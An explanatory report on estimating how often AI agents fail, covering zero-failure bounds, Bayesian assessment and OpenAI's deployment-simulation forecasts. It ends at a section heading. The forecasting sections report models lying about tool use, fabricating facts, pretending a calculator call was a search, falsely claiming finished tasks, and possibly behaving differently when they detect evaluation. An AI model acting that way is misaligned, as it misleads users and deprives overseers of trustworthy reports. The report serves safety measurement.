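# Sampled, adversarial and dependency-driven rare failures in estimates of AI reliability

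## What are the three kinds of rare failure, and what does a reliability estimate measure?

An AI system can work correctly almost all the time and still fail often enough to matter, if it handles enough tasks. The usual way to find out how often it fails is to count: take a sample of the system's work, look for failures, and work out from the count how often to expect them in future. Engineers developed this method for conventional software, such as the programs that protect nuclear reactors, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the text-generating systems on which most current AI agents run. (An agent, in this sense, is a model that acts through software tools, for instance by looking up an order or sending a payment.)

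Rare failures arise in three ways. Ordinary use can reach a weak spot by chance, a person can search for one deliberately, or a database or network the system relies on can break even though the system itself is no worse than before. Counting failures in ordinary use measures the rate of the first kind. It gives much less information about attacks and breakdowns, so a system can fail far more often than expected even when the estimate is sound.

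Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues distinguish testing software to find and remove defects from testing it to assess how reliable it already is. A team can fix twenty defects and still not know the failure rate, because users may rarely have triggered any of them.

### Failure probability and the operational profile

A reliability estimate is an estimate of the **failure probability per task**, the chance that a task drawn from a stated operational profile ends in failure. The **operational profile** is the probability distribution of tasks and conditions that a system meets in use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, describes the profile as an assignment of a probability to every possible input. It defines "input" very broadly, to include the load on the computer, memory contents left behind by an earlier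 program, and even a faulty memory cell, if they affect the result.

Suppose that conditions of type i make up a share qᵢ of all tasks, and that the system fails on a fraction fᵢ of the tasks of that type. The failure probability per task is then

p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + q₃f₃ + …

Littlewood and Strigini define an input so completely that the same input always produces the same output, so each f is either 0 or 1. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so it is more practical to let f take any value from 0 to 1.

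The example used from here on is invented, as are all its figures. An online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests, 1,000,000 tasks a month. A failure is a wrongful refund, in which the agent pays out money the shop does not owe. Suppose that in one task in 50,000, the recipient of a gift has already been refunded and the buyer now asks for the money too, and that the agent wrongly pays in one in five of these tasks. This weakness causes one failure in 250,000 tasks (1/50,000 × 1/5), or four a month. At a shop where such requests are ten times as common, the same agent would make forty of these mistakes a month.

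So a failure probability depends on both the system and how it is used. Littlewood and Strigini define the "size" of a fault as the probability of meeting an input that triggers it, and they note that operating systems have very different reliabilities for different users. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as the probability that a model will complete a set number of future tasks without failing, when the tasks follow a stated operational profile. If tasks are independent and the failure probability per task, p, stays fixed, the reliability over N tasks is (1 − p)ᴺ. The researchers also object to treating benchmark scores as reliability figures, because the questions in a fixed test set need not resemble what users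 ask.

### One defect, three ways to reach it

A **sampled failure** occurs in ordinary use, and its rate depends on how often the triggering input occurs and how often the system then fails. An **adversarial failure** occurs because someone chose or arranged inputs to cause it. A **dependency-driven failure** occurs because something the system relies on (a tool, data source, network, power supply, human operator or sandbox) is broken, overloaded or misconfigured. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment meant to contain what a program does.

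None of these definitions depends on what the failure looks like, and the gift refund example shows why. Suppose the agent sometimes checks the refund history under only the buyer's account, finds nothing, and concludes that nobody has been refunded.

The mistake is a sampled failure when an honest buyer triggers it because she doesn't know that her nephew returned the present, and all the shop's software is working as designed. It is an adversarial failure when a less honest customer notices the gap, sends presents to himself, and claims once as recipient and once as buyer, trying again with new wording whenever the agent checks properly. It is a dependency-driven failure when the refund-history service goes down for an hour and returns an empty reply for every account, so that the agent gives a second refund to any customer who asks about an earlier one.

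All three failures appear in the shop's accounts as two refunds on one order, but different factors determine how often their triggering conditions occur. The honest buyer's case depends on people's shopping habits, which change slowly. The fraudster's case depends on how much money he can make and how many people he tells. The outage case depends on the reliability of a service that the agent does not control.

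Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a similar case in industrial software. Some critical programs have a maintenance mode, switched on by a special combination of input values, in which they routinely fail at their normal job. The operating history that a developer gives a new customer will usually contain no examples of this mode. If the customer's own equipment occasionally produces that combination, the program will occasionally fail, even though the customer's use otherwise matches the recorded history. Ladkin adds that a malicious insider who knows the combination could keep the program out of action almost continually. The same defect can therefore have a failure rate anywhere from "infrequent" to "nearly always", depending on who supplies the input.

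### Satan's computer and Murphy's

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contains an early statement of the difference between random faults and an intelligent opponent. Its subject is cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of perhaps two to five messages that computers use to identify users and authenticate payments. Although these protocols are short, researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication, including one flaw found after twelve years and another after seventeen.

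The seventeen-year flaw was in a protocol that Needham had helped design. An attacker gets Alice to open a conversation with him, then forwards her messages to Bob while posing as Alice. Anderson and Needham compare it to playing two grandmasters at postal chess and copying each one's moves to the other. The flaw is easily fixed by putting the parties' names in the messages. But honest users have no reason to relay messages this way, so q in the formula above was practically zero until someone chose to attack, and a sample of honest traffic, however large, would probably never have contained the failure.

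Anderson and Needham describe a network under an adversary's control as a computer that gives "subtly and maliciously wrong" answers at the most inconvenient moment. They contrast this with the more common problem of programming "Murphy's" computer. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that reliable software has to cope with random errors and mistakes, while secure software has to cope with someone who keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

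Attackers don't need exotic flaws. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and electricity meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting ordinary blunders in design and management. One prepayment meter system protected the amount of credit on a customer's token but not the tariff, so a forged token with a tiny tariff would keep the meter running almost forever.

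### Two tests for an incident

Two questions are usually enough to classify a failure after the event.

- Would it recur at the same rate if nobody were trying to cause it?
- Would it have happened with every dependency healthy?

The table applies them to the three invented refund incidents and to a real bank fraud that Anderson and Needham recount.

| Incident | Same rate with nobody trying? | Would happen with all dependencies healthy? | Kind |
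|---|---|---|---|
| Honest buyer asks for money already returned to the recipient (invented) | Yes | Yes | Sampled |
| Customer sends himself presents in order to claim twice (invented) | No | Yes | Adversarial |
| History service returns empty replies for an hour (invented) | Yes | No | Dependency-driven |
| Card fraud on teller machines built to work offline | No | No | Mixed |

The bank fraud exploited a system that a large British bank used to let customers withdraw a little cash while its mainframes were busy with overnight batch processing. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the teller machines the key, so that they could check the PIN without the mainframe. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder found that he could put someone else's account number on his own card, type his own PIN, and empty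 the other person's account. He taught the trick to others, and after at least two trials and some bad publicity the bank moved to fully online processing.

The answer to the question about intent is no, because people rarely rewrite bank cards by accident. The answer to the question about dependencies is less clear, because the mainframes were offline as planned rather than broken. Still, the weak check existed only to make up for a missing dependency, and the bank ended the fraud by making that dependency permanently available. It seems best to record such a case under both headings, because the losses depended on both the criminals and the offline mode.

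The question about intent can be hard to answer from logs, because the fraudster's second claim and the honest buyer's may be worded identically. Answering the question about dependencies requires a complete list of them, and developers can overlook one. Ladkin describes an assessment in which the developer was certain that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals and had taken steps to avoid that dependency. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

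If hardware faults and system load count as inputs, as they do for Littlewood and Strigini, then in principle a sufficiently complete operational profile would include every outage, and dependency-driven failures would be sampled failures with an unusual trigger. In practice, a month of records may hold a million customer requests and a single outage, or none, so it gives a good estimate of the frequency of customer requests but a very poor one of the frequency of outages. Attacks are also hard to treat as sampled failures, because their frequency depends on whether they succeed. The bank's losses grew because the trick worked and its inventor passed it on, and nobody could have estimated the probability of that from an earlier month of withdrawals.

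### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the shop in this invented example picks 300,000 of the month's 1,000,000 refund tasks at random, has people review them, and finds no wrongful refunds. The observed failure rate is zero, but this doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, a single task succeeds with probability 1 − p and all n tasks succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The **zero-failure bound** is the highest failure probability still compatible, at a stated confidence, with having seen no failures. For 95% confidence, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for p:

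(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

With n = 300,000, the bound is 1 in 100,000, or about 10 wrongful refunds a month across the shop's million tasks. At 99% confidence, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6, matching Ladkin's tables, and the bound rises to about 15 a month.

Medical statisticians know this formula as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written mainly for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong with it so far. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per hundred million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse requires 275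 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by that rate.

"Confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao and colleagues explain. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. Calculating that probability would require a prior judgment about the system's reliability, which can greatly change how much testing is needed. Under the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million failure-free miles, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

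The figure of "about 10 a month" is the top of a range that begins at zero, not a forecast, and much lower rates are also consistent with the clean review. For example, if the gift-refund mistake occurs in one task in 250,000, a review of 300,000 tasks would contain no instance of it about three times in ten. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that a 95% bound chosen to be conservative can backfire when it is used in later predictions or decisions. They prefer a candid estimate that uses all the available information.

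Littlewood and Strigini give formulas for one such estimate. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is considered equally likely before the test, the average estimate after T clean tasks is 1/(T + 2). For the invented agent, that gives a little over three wrongful refunds a month, a third of the bound. Under the same assumption, there is only about a 23% chance that the next million tasks will include no wrongful refund. A manager who heard "no failures in 300,000" would probably have guessed higher. The starting assumption is open to dispute, and it strongly affects the answer when the data contain no failures.

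### The conditions behind the bound

The derivation used three assumptions, and a reviewer can check none of them by looking at the number.

The tasks must be independent, meaning that one success or failure does not change the odds of the next. Ladkin finds this plausible for software that returns to a defined starting state after each use, as some reactor protection systems do. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider independence reasonable when every task runs in a fresh session, but not when memory or tool use links one outcome to the next. The refund agent uses tools, so by their criterion its tasks are not independent, even if it keeps no memory of earlier customers. A fault in the history service would affect many tasks together, so 300,000 tasks exposed to the same faults provide less information than 300,000 independent ones.

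The estimate also assumes that neither the inputs nor the system will change. Ladkin requires the future distribution of inputs to be identical to the recorded one, and his maintenance-mode example shows that a difference at a single point can invalidate the estimate. Zhao and colleagues note that developers keep updating autonomous cars while testing them, which undermines the idea of a constant failure rate. For the shop, a new return policy, a Christmas rush or a new model behind the agent would each break the assumption. The shop could replay last month's conversations through the new model, but the old bound would still apply only to the old model.

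The third assumption is that the reviewers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of harm from medical treatments, makes the same point about trials that report no side effects: ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Littlewood and Strigini build the answer into the calculation. If reviewers catch a fraction c of failures, the chance that a task produces a *noticed* failure is c × p, and it is this smaller probability that the clean record limits. Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 80%. Then

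(1 − 0.8p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/(0.8n) = 3.75/n

and for the invented 300,000 tasks the bound rises from 1 to 1.25 in 100,000, or about 12 or 13 wrongful refunds a month.

This correction is modest only because it assumes that the reviewers are equally likely to miss every kind of failure, which may not be true. A reviewer who looks up refunds under the buyer's account, as the agent does, will approve every duplicate gift refund in the sample. The reviewers could then catch well over 80% of wrongful refunds overall but no duplicate gift refunds, and the 300,000 clean reviews would set no limit on how often those occur.

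## How much can ordinary traffic reveal about rare failures?

The zero-failure bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of failure-free tasks, so claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many of them. For very reliable systems, the number soon becomes impractically large. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about software in 1993, and Butler and Finelli published a similar warning the same year. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) restate the conclusion that some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free running could give enough confidence that they are. Such a requirement is usually called "ultra-high reliability".

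Suppose a good self-driving car would cause one death per ten billion miles, a rate that Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this takes 30 billion miles without a death. When they wrote, Waymo's cars had driven themselves a little over 20 million miles, less than a thousandth of that distance. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but simulated miles count only to the extent that the simulation is realistic. A single death could also make the earlier miles less useful as evidence, because the manufacturer would probably have to redesign the car and those miles would have been driven by the old design.

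The invented refund agent has the same problem on a less dramatic scale. To show that it makes fewer than one wrongful refund in 10 million tasks, the shop would need to review 30 million tasks and find no wrongful refunds. That would mean checking every task for two and a half years, and the shop would surely have replaced the model behind the agent by then.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

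Testers usually have some evidence before testing begins, though. A car manufacturer, for example, has simulation results and design reviews before any car reaches a public road. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the test record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few testers can justify one, and a test record without failures does little to correct a poor prior.

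In **conservative Bayesian inference**, the assessor states only as much about the prior as the evidence supports, for example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

For a clean record the worst case is simple enough to write down. Let ε be the failure rate that the designers aimed for, θ the assessor's confidence before testing that they achieved it, and p the higher rate that the test is supposed to rule out. In the analysis by Zhao and colleagues of road testing, the most pessimistic prior has only two points. It places all of θ at ε itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because of all the systems that violate the claim, those are the likeliest to produce a clean record.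 After n clean tasks, the confidence c that the true rate is below p is

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For small rates, solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Putting in the numbers for human drivers reproduces the 69 million and 476 million miles that separate a confident assessor from a doubtful one.

Suppose the refund agent's designers aimed for 1 wrongful refund in 1,000,000 tasks, and the shop wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 (all figures invented). An assessor who begins 90% sure that the designers succeeded needs about 83,000 clean reviews. One who begins 50% sure needs about 327,000, close to the 300,000 that the zero-failure bound requires, and one who begins 10% sure needs about 571,000. An assessor who begins 95% sure needs none, because she already has the required confidence. Any reduction in the number of reviews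 therefore comes entirely from the prior evidence and is justified only if that evidence is sound.

As p approaches ε, the required number of tasks grows without bound, so no amount of failure-free operation can support a claim better than the original design goal. Zhao and colleagues point out that this follows from the assessor's statement, which gives no information about how far below ε the rate might lie.

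A failure during the test greatly increases the mileage required. In one calculation, an assessor using a uniform prior (every rate equally likely) needs 1.15 billion miles to support a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death. A conservative method from the same analysis, starting from 90% confidence in a design goal a hundred times safer than human drivers, requires 3.88 billion.

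For cars, they suggest that 90% confidence could come from a separate safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle whatever the machine-learned part does and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. The shop might do something similar with a fixed rule in its payment software that blocks a second refund on the same order. But they think no one has yet solved the general problem of justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now want from self-driving cars.

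*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this worst-case reasoning to how likely the software is to run without failure in future, which an operator may care about more.

### When a conservative method gives an optimistic answer

"Conservative" describes only the choice of prior. The calculation can still be too optimistic if failures don't occur the way the statistical model assumes, or if the records are incomplete.

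In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model clustered failures with two parameters: x, the overall probability of failure, and λ, the probability of failure on a task when the previous task failed. Tasks are independent if λ equals x. If λ is larger, failures cluster, with long failure-free stretches between them.

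The effect on a clean record is easy to work out. When x is small, the chance that a failure follows a success is about (1 − λ)x, and it is this product that the clean record limits. The bound on x therefore becomes roughly

x ≈ 3 / [(1 − λ)n]

If the refund agent's failures came in runs averaging 100 tasks (λ = 0.99), 300,000 clean reviews in a row would give a bound of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 (these figures are also invented). If λ = 1, the probability of a clean record is 1 − x however long the test lasts, so further testing adds no evidence. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", and they let the assessor enter a degree of doubt about the assumption instead.

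*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if an assessor has any doubt that outcomes are independent, worst-case confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, then eventually falls back towards zero. An independent process with a high failure rate cannot produce an enormously long clean run, but a clustered one can during a benign stretch. Past some point, each extra clean result makes a benign stretch a more likely explanation for the run.

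Their main subject is missing detail. They consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing something dangerous, but a log might record only that it failed. An assessor might think it cautious to treat all failures alike and apply the conservative method.

If no failures have been recorded, assessors who distinguish the two types of failure need exactly as many clean results as those who don't. After one failure, the numbers they need differ greatly. In the example, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who takes account of the type of failure then needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. If the prior evidence concerns only the total failure rate, with no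 separate minimum for each type, the assessor who takes account of type can never regain that confidence.

Evidence about the total failure rate is compatible with the belief that a reliable monitor practically never makes one of the two mistakes. If the monitor then makes that mistake, it is more likely that the monitor was never reliable than that something nearly impossible happened. An assessor who counts the failure without noting which mistake it was will miss this.

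When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split and reporting the lowest. With two failures, the possible splits are two of one kind, two of the other, or one of each. Their model leaves out mistaken labels, so their method doesn't address the errors of a reviewer who approves every duplicate gift refund.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

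The methods described so far need a record of the system in use, but AI developers replace their systems quickly. OpenAI deployed four models of its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. A record of GPT-5.1's failures is at best a rough guide to GPT-5.2's. When they lack a record for a new model, developers have usually relied on test questions, many of them deliberately difficult. These show whether a model can fail but give little idea of how often it will fail in use.

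Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to get closer to a rate. **Deployment simulation** means replaying recorded conversations with a new model's answers to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. The OpenAI team proceeds in five steps:

1. They pick user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. For each one they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and delete everything after it.
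2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet put on the list.
4. The team adds any new kinds, fixes the instructions for the AI grader that will detect each kind, and counts. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

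Keeping the same graders before and after release prevents a change in grading from being mistaken for a change in the model, but it doesn't make the graders correct. If a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment, and nine involved behaviour such as inventing the results of a tool. The team registered its forecasts publicly before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. It made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

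OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues also compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Those tests use real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. For disallowed content across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the adversarially selected prompts in seven.

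The simulation clearly did better, but over a small number of cases, and its lead depends partly on how ties are counted. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where every model had scored zero failures on the test, and the resulting ties were counted as errors. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. Still, it seems fair to count the ties as errors, because a test on which every model scores zero can't detect a change. Over all 27 cases, including those where little changed, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16.

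Another advantage is that replayed conversations don't look like tests. Models can sometimes detect an evaluation and may behave differently during it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and evaluation, it classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluation. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of conventional test sets that way.

### Where the forecasts failed

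The researchers had predicted that their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat a much simpler method, assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The results did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

A few categories show what happened. The figures are cases per 100,000 answers.

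| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools that nobody could have foreseen from the old rate. For harassment and fabricated facts, the old rate was the better predictor. Many categories barely changed between the two models, and for those, assuming no change is hard to improve on, while the simulation's biases add error to its estimates.

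The simulation had a smaller error than last month's figures in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This result matters most for a release decision, because a developer mainly wants warning of large changes. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, and so can't tell when to trust the simulation over last month's figures.

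The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, an underestimate by a factor of 21. The simulation also got the direction wrong, forecasting a steep fall when the behaviour became about three times as common. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because in a simulation of some 200,000 answers the forecast corresponds to three or four cases, and the real rate would have produced about 70. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands. Calculator hacking doesn't fully explain the disappointing average, since by their published scores the simulation would still have been slightly behind without it.

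The researchers' simulation did better than the difficult prompts on rates, as opposed to directions, in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). It had done better in eight before they corrected a mistake in the comparison, which they did after seeing the outcomes. They say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, despite the p-value.

The study's best evidence that the audit can find something new also involves calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that an audit of simulated traffic would have found it before that release. They describe this as limited evidence. The test was retrospective and covered one fairly common behaviour.

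An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which led to the conclusion that no new kind occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000. The zero-failure bound for that sample would be about 1 in 230,000. The published bound is weaker because it assumes that the audit would reliably notice a behaviour only after ten appearances, and it allows for up to ten new behaviours at once. This makes it more believable, though it still depends on the audit catching every behaviour that appears ten times.

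### Separating a bad simulation from a change in prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To find out which, the team ran an extra simulation after release, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Here the model and the mix of prompts are the same as in real use, so any remaining difference must come from the simulated environment (or from chance). Comparing this run with the original forecast, which used prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic, isolates the effect of the prompts. The two errors multiply:

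forecast / real rate = (GPT-5.4 on old prompts / GPT-5.4 on new prompts) × (GPT-5.4 on new prompts / real rate)

The first three quantities on the right come from simulation, and the last comes from real traffic. The errors can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that both were small.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, which implies that the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. They suspect the cause was a difference between the software they used to generate answers and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this mismatch.

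This is encouraging, because a developer can repair a simulation but can't control what people will type. But the result comes from a series of similar models, and the researchers warn that it isn't evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. Prompts also change between releases. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that. The researchers took prompts from a long period to cover seasonal variation, but now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

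### What the sample leaves out

Some failures are too rare to show up in a sample of ordinary traffic, and OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The invented gift-refund mistake, at 1 in 250,000, falls just below the limit. The researchers suggest, as future work, testing failure-prone inputs more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, which could lower the limit.

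Other failures are missing because the conversations are. The main study covered ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out:

- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- traffic through the API, the interface by which other companies' software calls the model
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- temporary chats and OpenAI's own employees
- any conversation with a file attached.

A shop's refund agent would probably use the API, and a customer might well attach a photograph of a damaged parcel. None of the published error rates necessarily applies to the agent.

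Recorded traffic also underrepresents people who have given up on a product. People who leave after a bad answer send no more messages, so the kinds of request that drove them away become rarer in later samples, even if the new model would bring them back. Similarly, if a release adds a tool, no old conversation contains a request that depends on it. The researchers note that even reweighted sampling can't reveal risks that old prompts don't trigger.

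The simulation also stops after a single answer. Real users respond to what a model tells them, and may press harder or change the subject. In the team's early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may well hold for average rates in ordinary chat, but it seems less safe to assume for long tasks where an early mistake affects everything after it.

### Doing it without private data

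Only the developer has recent private conversations, so it is difficult for anyone else to check a forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these through three GPT-5-series models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. The public data also showed which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

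An outside auditor could get a rough idea from public chat data of which failures are common and which are rare. But when Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a larger comparison with five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, as in the others. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

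Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. OpenAI's graders use this reasoning to judge, for instance, whether a false statement was deliberate. In the main study, hiding it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Simulating the tools

Agent tasks are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. The team could not reconstruct all of these, and running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the harm they wanted to forecast.

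This part of the study used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. GPT-5.4 had originally done the tasks, and GPT-5.5 redid the last step of each while a second language model simulated the tools' replies. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, another model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

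That result applies only to one judge, built on the same model as the simulator, and to tasks for which the team had a complete copy of the code. More reassuringly, when the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

The method is limited when tools break. Williams and colleagues mention that access to the original run helps the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a brief service outage, and that this may be important because "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment". They give no figure for how often. If they are right, some of the worst behaviour occurs when a tool has failed, and a replay includes such failures only as often as they occurred in the recorded runs. Even then, the original run becomes a poorer guide once the new model takes a different path and calls tools the old one never used.

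Suppose the invented shop replays a month of refund requests through a new model, and the refund-history service worked perfectly throughout that month. A faithful simulator will supply a correct history for each of the million tasks. The shop could then forecast the new model's ordinary mistakes very well without learning whether it pays refunds when the service returns an empty history.

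## Can deliberately biased sampling measure failures that traffic rarely shows?

Replayed conversations contain rare situations only as often as they occurred, so OpenAI's simulation cannot measure failures much rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Testers can get past this limit by testing rare situations far more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. To do this, they need to know how often the situations really occur, which is often the hardest number to obtain.

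### The formula and what it requires

**Importance sampling** means testing failure-prone inputs more often than they occur, then weighting the results back to their true frequency. Let P(z) be the probability of input z in real use and Q(z) its probability in the test. The tester draws N inputs from Q, sets f(zᵢ) to 1 if the system fails on input zᵢ and to 0 if it doesn't, and calculates

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

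If an input appears a thousand times more often in the test than in real use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, this weighting cancels the oversampling, because the test draws input z with probability Q(z), and multiplying by the weight P(z)/Q(z) gives P(z), the input's share of real use.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models. For the estimate to be right on average, the paper states, Q must be above zero for every input that can both occur and cause a failure. If Q leaves out such an input, the estimate omits its failures, and nothing in the results reveals the omission.

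A Q barely above zero is not much better. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage". Suppose one kind of request makes up 1 in 100 real tasks but only 1 in 10,000 tests, and always causes a failure. A run of 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of missing it, leaving the estimate one percentage point too low. If the request turns up once, its weight of 100 adds ten percentage points instead of one. These errors cancel over many runs, but a tester usually has only one. Kim and colleagues guard against this by drawing a share λ of the tests from P itself, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the weight here falls from 100 to about 9.

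The formula also needs P for every input tested. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses this for self-driving cars, which manufacturers often test in constructed dangerous scenarios. These tests supply only the failure rates f in the earlier formula, p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + …, so calculating the overall rate also requires the natural frequencies q.

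Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of these would barely change the failure rate. Constructed tests aren't always better than random driving at finding faults. In one case that Zhao and colleagues analyse, the only fault is in one of n types of scenario, and the testers divide their tests equally among the types. This works better than random driving if the faulty type makes up much less than 1/n of real driving, and worse if it makes up much more.

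### A request that occurs once in 100,000 tasks

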